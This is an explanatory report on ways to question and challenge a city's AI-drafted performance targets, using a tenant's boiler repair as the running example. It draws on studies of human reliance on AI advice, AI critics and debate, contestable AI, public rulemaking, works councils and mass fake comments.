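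## How can an objective be challenged?

If a form records "not known" beside a target of "14 days", people have a good reason to object to the target. The best time to object is before the manager signs, because after that, most of the people who want the target changed will already have been hurt by it.

Suppose the repairs office also maintains several hundred flats that the city rents out, and those repairs count towards the same target. A tenant's boiler fails in January. Under the target, the office has 14 days to fix it, the same as for a flickering streetlight. Several checks could have revealed this problem with the target before she reported the fault. Researchers have tested checks similar to most of these, though seldom on targets.

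### Writing a target before seeing the draft

The manager could write down a target before opening the assistant's draft. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order with 150 people, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. They also saw an assessment of each case, supposedly from an AI system, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case. In that case, 66.2% of the people who made a judgment before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

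Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's opinion and had to confirm or change their answer. At that point, 43.2% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Of all 150 people, 25 adopted the AI's wrong answer, 58 gave the right one and 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. The bad advice seems to have left people unsure more often than it convinced them.

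The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first, and then moved about halfway to the AI's figure. On average,

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's figure − first estimate) = 0.51.

If the repairs manager responded in the same way, after writing 70% and then reading 90% in the draft, they would approve about 80%. That would be reasonable if the draft's figure were as well founded as the manager's, but the experts moved toward the AI's figure whether or not it was better than theirs.

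Ignoring the AI can also lead to worse judgments. In the two court cases where the AI's opinion was right, 63.2% of the people who saw it before judging got both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. The manager should therefore read the AI's draft, but keep the earlier version next to it and write one sentence explaining any difference.

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds on 199 people looking for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. Some had to answer first, some had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The three designs worked about equally well. When the AI was wrong, people using them followed it 48% of the time, compared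 with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

The designs made no difference to accuracy across all the questions, including those the AI got right, and people found them more complicated. The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a city shouldn't choose its review form by asking managers which one they prefer.

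The experiment closest to reviewing a draft objective had confusing results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, such as reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. Some participants had to name an assumption behind a step, some had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and the rest did both or neither.

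The people who named assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. They accepted significantly fewer than people who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no question. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, naming assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than answering no question. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful. This evidence is too weak to justify adding either question to every form. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that reflective questions made people think more critically, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

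### Asking for rival targets

The office could require the assistant to propose several targets and explain the trade-offs of each. For example, it might offer the 14-day target, a 24-hour deadline for heating and dangerous faults with a longer one for everything else, and a limit on the longest wait. The manager would then have to choose among them and would see heating mentioned in the second option.

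*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a similar approach called "evaluative AI". The person picks an option to explore, and the system gives the evidence for and against it but doesn't have to recommend anything. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this with 302 people who estimated whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Some saw the model's recommendation with an explanation, while others saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges. When the model was wrong, people who saw its recommendation gave the same wrong answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for people who saw the evidence for each range. The second group took no longer to decide.

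The people comparing options also departed from the model's right answers more often, in 24.4% of cases compared with 17.8%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong in a share e of cases, comparing options avoids about 20.6e wrong answers per 100 cases and loses 6.6(1 − e) right ones. The two are equal when

20.6e = 6.6(1 − e), or e ≈ 0.24.

The model in the experiment was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a model that was wrong less than about a quarter of the time, the method would do more harm than good. The true threshold is probably higher, because people who avoided one wrong answer sometimes chose another.

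This calculation suits house prices better than targets, because a city may have several defensible targets. The comparison can still give the wrong answer when the evidence is misleading or incomplete. In a follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house favored "medium" when the answer was "high", and every participant who compared the options chose "medium". If the assistant has no record of how long tenants went without heating, it may understate the drawbacks of the single deadline in every comparison.

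### Arguing against the draft

Another person or AI model could try to show that the target is wrong. A model can search every repair record for a counterexample, which few colleagues would have time to do. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to people's in 63% of cases, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

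In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a subject closer to public policy. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser.

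The questions in these experiments had right answers. A debate about the repairs target could establish that 40 boilers failed last winter and that fixing each within a day would delay other jobs, but it could not establish how much longer the city should leave a pothole to get a boiler fixed sooner.

A critic may also make the same mistakes as the drafter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one large set of test results. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

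Suppose 20 of 100 draft targets are flawed. An AI critic that catches 70% of the flawed targets misses six. If it tends to miss the same flaws as the drafter and catches only 30%, it misses 14, and the manager has a favorable report on each of them. Adding more models may only increase the pressure on the manager to agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies advice from several AIs, concludes that designers need to manage the pressure on users to conform.

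Giving the critic different information is likely to help more than buying a critic from a different company. If the assistant wrote the target from last year's plan, the critic should get the repair records and the tenants' complaints. The manager could also ask the critic for the best case against the draft, instead of asking whether the draft is sound. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when they saw reasons the AI might be mistaken than when they saw reasons in its favor.

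A human critic should preferably be someone who disagrees with the target. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared real dissenters with people playing devil's advocate and found that real dissent led groups to think of more solutions. The crew leader who has to tell tenants to wait is a better choice than a colleague from finance whose turn it is to object. But the crew leader works for the manager, so the office would have to make it safe to say that the manager's target is bad.

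### Reasons for saying yes

Requiring a reason for accepting an objective, as well as for rejecting it, would remove an incentive to sign, but the nearest experiment had discouraging results. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people, mostly students, two tasks. In each, participants chose the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard of AI ratings, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group was told that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. Another group read that such systems make errors.

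The people who expected to explain themselves felt more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better applicants. The people warned about errors opened 15 pages of detailed information in the first task, compared with eight for people who got neither message. They didn't choose significantly better applicants either, but they were more satisfied with their choices. Giving a city's managers such a warning might therefore make them more confident without changing the targets.

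People who got neither message already chose more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there wasn't much room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which making people responsible for the overall result did improve their checking and their decisions. Nobody seems to have tested the exact change proposed here, which is to require reasons for both accepting and rejecting a drafted target; Beck and colleagues added work only to rejections.

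The manager's reason will probably matter mainly if someone questions it. If they write "our crews can do it in 14 days", a council member can ask whether that includes boilers.

### Saving deep review for a few goals

An office that applied all these steps to every target would soon fill in the forms without thinking. If a thorough review takes three days, reviewing 40 targets takes 120 working days, or about half of one person's year, while reviewing six takes 18 days.

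The US Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) requires extra scrutiny of costly rules. If a rule would cost the economy at least $100 million a year, or 75,000 jobs over five years, the department must publish an achievable objective for it and explain how it will measure progress. At $500 million or 250,000 jobs, the department must hold a formal hearing if someone shows that the rule depends on seriously disputed facts that ordinary comments are unlikely to settle. A neutral officer presides, and participants can cross-examine witnesses.

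The city could decide which targets to review by asking how badly each one could hurt someone, how many other decisions depend on it, and how long a mistake would go unnoticed. A cost threshold would be harder to dispute, but it would miss the repairs target, which costs almost nothing to adopt. Managers who want to avoid a review may call every target routine, so the auditor should also review a few randomly chosen targets that were labeled routine.

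### What an outsider needs

None of this helps a tenant whose problem didn't occur to anyone in the office. Researchers on contestable AI study how people can dispute what a system does to them. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2022) reviews this work and recommends features that include explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares laws that set out a detailed procedure for a challenge with laws that only state a general standard.

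Most of this literature concerns decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan. Applied to an objective, it suggests that a challenger needs six things:

| Requirement | For the repairs target |
|---|---|
| Notice | Tenants can find the target, its purpose, the alternatives and the part AI played in drafting it |
| Standing | Tenants, their associations and the crews can all object |
| Grounds | The evidence is wrong, the target harms its own purpose, or nobody considered an affected group |
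| Deadline | The city answers within 30 days, or within days if someone is in danger |
| Power | The person or committee hearing the challenge can suspend or change the target |
| Answer | The city states what it decided and why, and publishes this |

Someone who simply prefers another target should take the objection to the council, because the disagreement is political. But a tenant shouldn't have to prove that the target caused her delay, because the harm may be spread over hundreds of homes and only the office has the records.

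People can be dissatisfied with a system even when it lets them appeal. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways of appealing against an account suspension. None made people feel that the system was fairer or more accountable than having no appeal at all. Checking whether challenges to a target ever lead to changes is a better test than checking whether an appeal process exists.

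Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, argue that people who receive public benefits should have a say before an agency adopts an AI system, and in how it is designed and used. They also want reviewers to have the time and support to overturn the system's decisions. They admit that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work best for benefits. Their argument for early involvement applies well to the repairs target, because tenants who have spent a winter in a city flat know which repairs are urgent.

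### Existing ways to object

US federal rulemaking meets most of these requirements on paper. Under the Transportation Department's procedures, the department must provide the data, studies and models behind a proposed rule and, if the rule is significant, explain why it rejected the alternatives. The public normally gets at least 30 days to comment on minor rules and 60 on significant ones. The department must answer each significant issue people raise. Later, anyone can petition it to change, repeal or review a rule, and it must tell the petitioner what it decided.

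The same department wants Gemini to draft a rule in 20 minutes. Its procedures require it to publish the material information it relied on, but they don't clearly cover a chatbot that supplied the wording or suggested the objective. A member of the public could therefore see the studies behind an inspection interval without learning that a model had proposed it.

Public hearings let people question officials directly, but those who attend often differ from those a target affects. Einstein, Palmer and Glick found in *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019) that speakers at local planning meetings in Massachusetts were more likely than other residents to be older, male and homeowners. A tenant without heating may not come to an evening hearing, so the city would do better to visit the flats or ask the tenants' association.

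Employees have a stronger position in some countries. German companies with employee-elected works councils need the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance, and to set performance bonuses. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A works council that has to assess an employer's use of AI is entitled to an outside expert. German public employees have staff councils under separate laws.

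These rights cover how a target affects employees more than whether the target is good. If the repairs office used software to track each worker's closures, the software would probably need the works council's agreement, but a manager's chat with an AI assistant might not. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see the data and so couldn't use it to monitor anyone. A works council also represents the crews and not the tenants, who might want a night shift that the crews don't.

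### Learning of a target too late

People rarely read a city's performance plan. The tenant will probably hear of the 14-day target when somebody on the phone uses it to explain why she has to wait. She can't take part in a consultation that closed in December, so the city needs a procedure for reopening a target, similar to the federal petition.

The office could also tell people about the target when it matters to them. The message confirming a repair request could read, "Our target is 14 days. If this is unsafe for you, or you think the target is wrong, reply here." Replies about safety should go to a dispatcher immediately, and replies about the target should go to someone who can change it. Otherwise the office may keep fixing individual boilers without anybody reconsidering the deadline.

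### Too many comments to read

Making it easier to object also makes it easier to flood an agency with objections. This happened before modern chatbots. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet rules were fake. One college student had used software to submit 7.7 million of them. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal from Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss later withdrew them.

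Banning AI-written comments would be a mistake. A tenant who writes poorly, or is writing in a second language, may explain her problem much better with a chatbot's help. Strict identity checks could deter tenants who fear the city, which is their landlord. Officials can avoid much of the problem with mass-produced comments by answering arguments instead of counting comments. They need to answer an argument only once even if it appears in ten thousand comments, though they still have to find the other arguments among the copies.

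AI can help with this, but a summary may leave out the objection that matters. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that it identified nearly the same themes as officials had. That is useful for common opinions. Suppose, though, that the city receives 5,000 comments about its repairs plan and three concern heating. A summary of every theme raised by at least 1% of people would leave them out. If an official read 200 comments at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the three would be about

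1 − 0.96³ ≈ 12%.

The city should ask the model to list every distinct argument in the comments, including those made only once, with a link to the original comment. An official can then read the rare ones in full. The auditor could test this by giving the model a set of practice comments, only one of which is about a broken boiler, and checking whether its argument appears in the list.

### The tenant's challenge

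The tenant reports her boiler on 6 January. The repair needs a part and half a day's work, and the dispatcher keeps scheduling quicker jobs first. By 21 January her request has missed the deadline, so finishing it can no longer improve the office's figures. She complains on 3 February. A complaints officer finds that the dispatcher followed the rules, sends a crew two days later and closes the case. The target stays the same, and the next tenant whose boiler fails will have the same problem.

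If she could also challenge the target, its record would give her good grounds to object that nobody had considered heating. A council committee with the power to change the target could set a 24-hour deadline for heating failures, but if the committee took 30 days to answer her objection, most of the winter would be over.

The manager approved the target on 12 November, and people could have noticed the flaw at several points:

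| Check | When | What it would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Manager writes a target first | 12 November, before the draft | The manager thinks of heating |
| Assistant offers rival targets | 12 November, with the draft | One rival separates urgent repairs |
| Critic argues against the draft | 12 November, before signing | The critic has last winter's boiler records |
| Manager gives a reason for accepting | 12 November, at signing | Someone asks whether the reason covers heating |
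| Deep review | Late November | The auditor selects this target |
| Public consultation | December | Tenants hear about it, and their comments survive the summary |
| Tenant's challenge | February | She knows that she can object |

The manager could have caught the flaw earliest by writing a target before seeing the draft. This would take a few minutes, but a manager thinking about potholes might forget the flats, and the court experiment suggests that even a good first answer can weaken after the manager sees the draft. Both problems could be reduced by including a question on the form about which repairs can't wait two weeks, and keeping the answer next to the draft until someone signs. A manager who isn't sure can ask the crew leader, who will know that boilers belong on the list.
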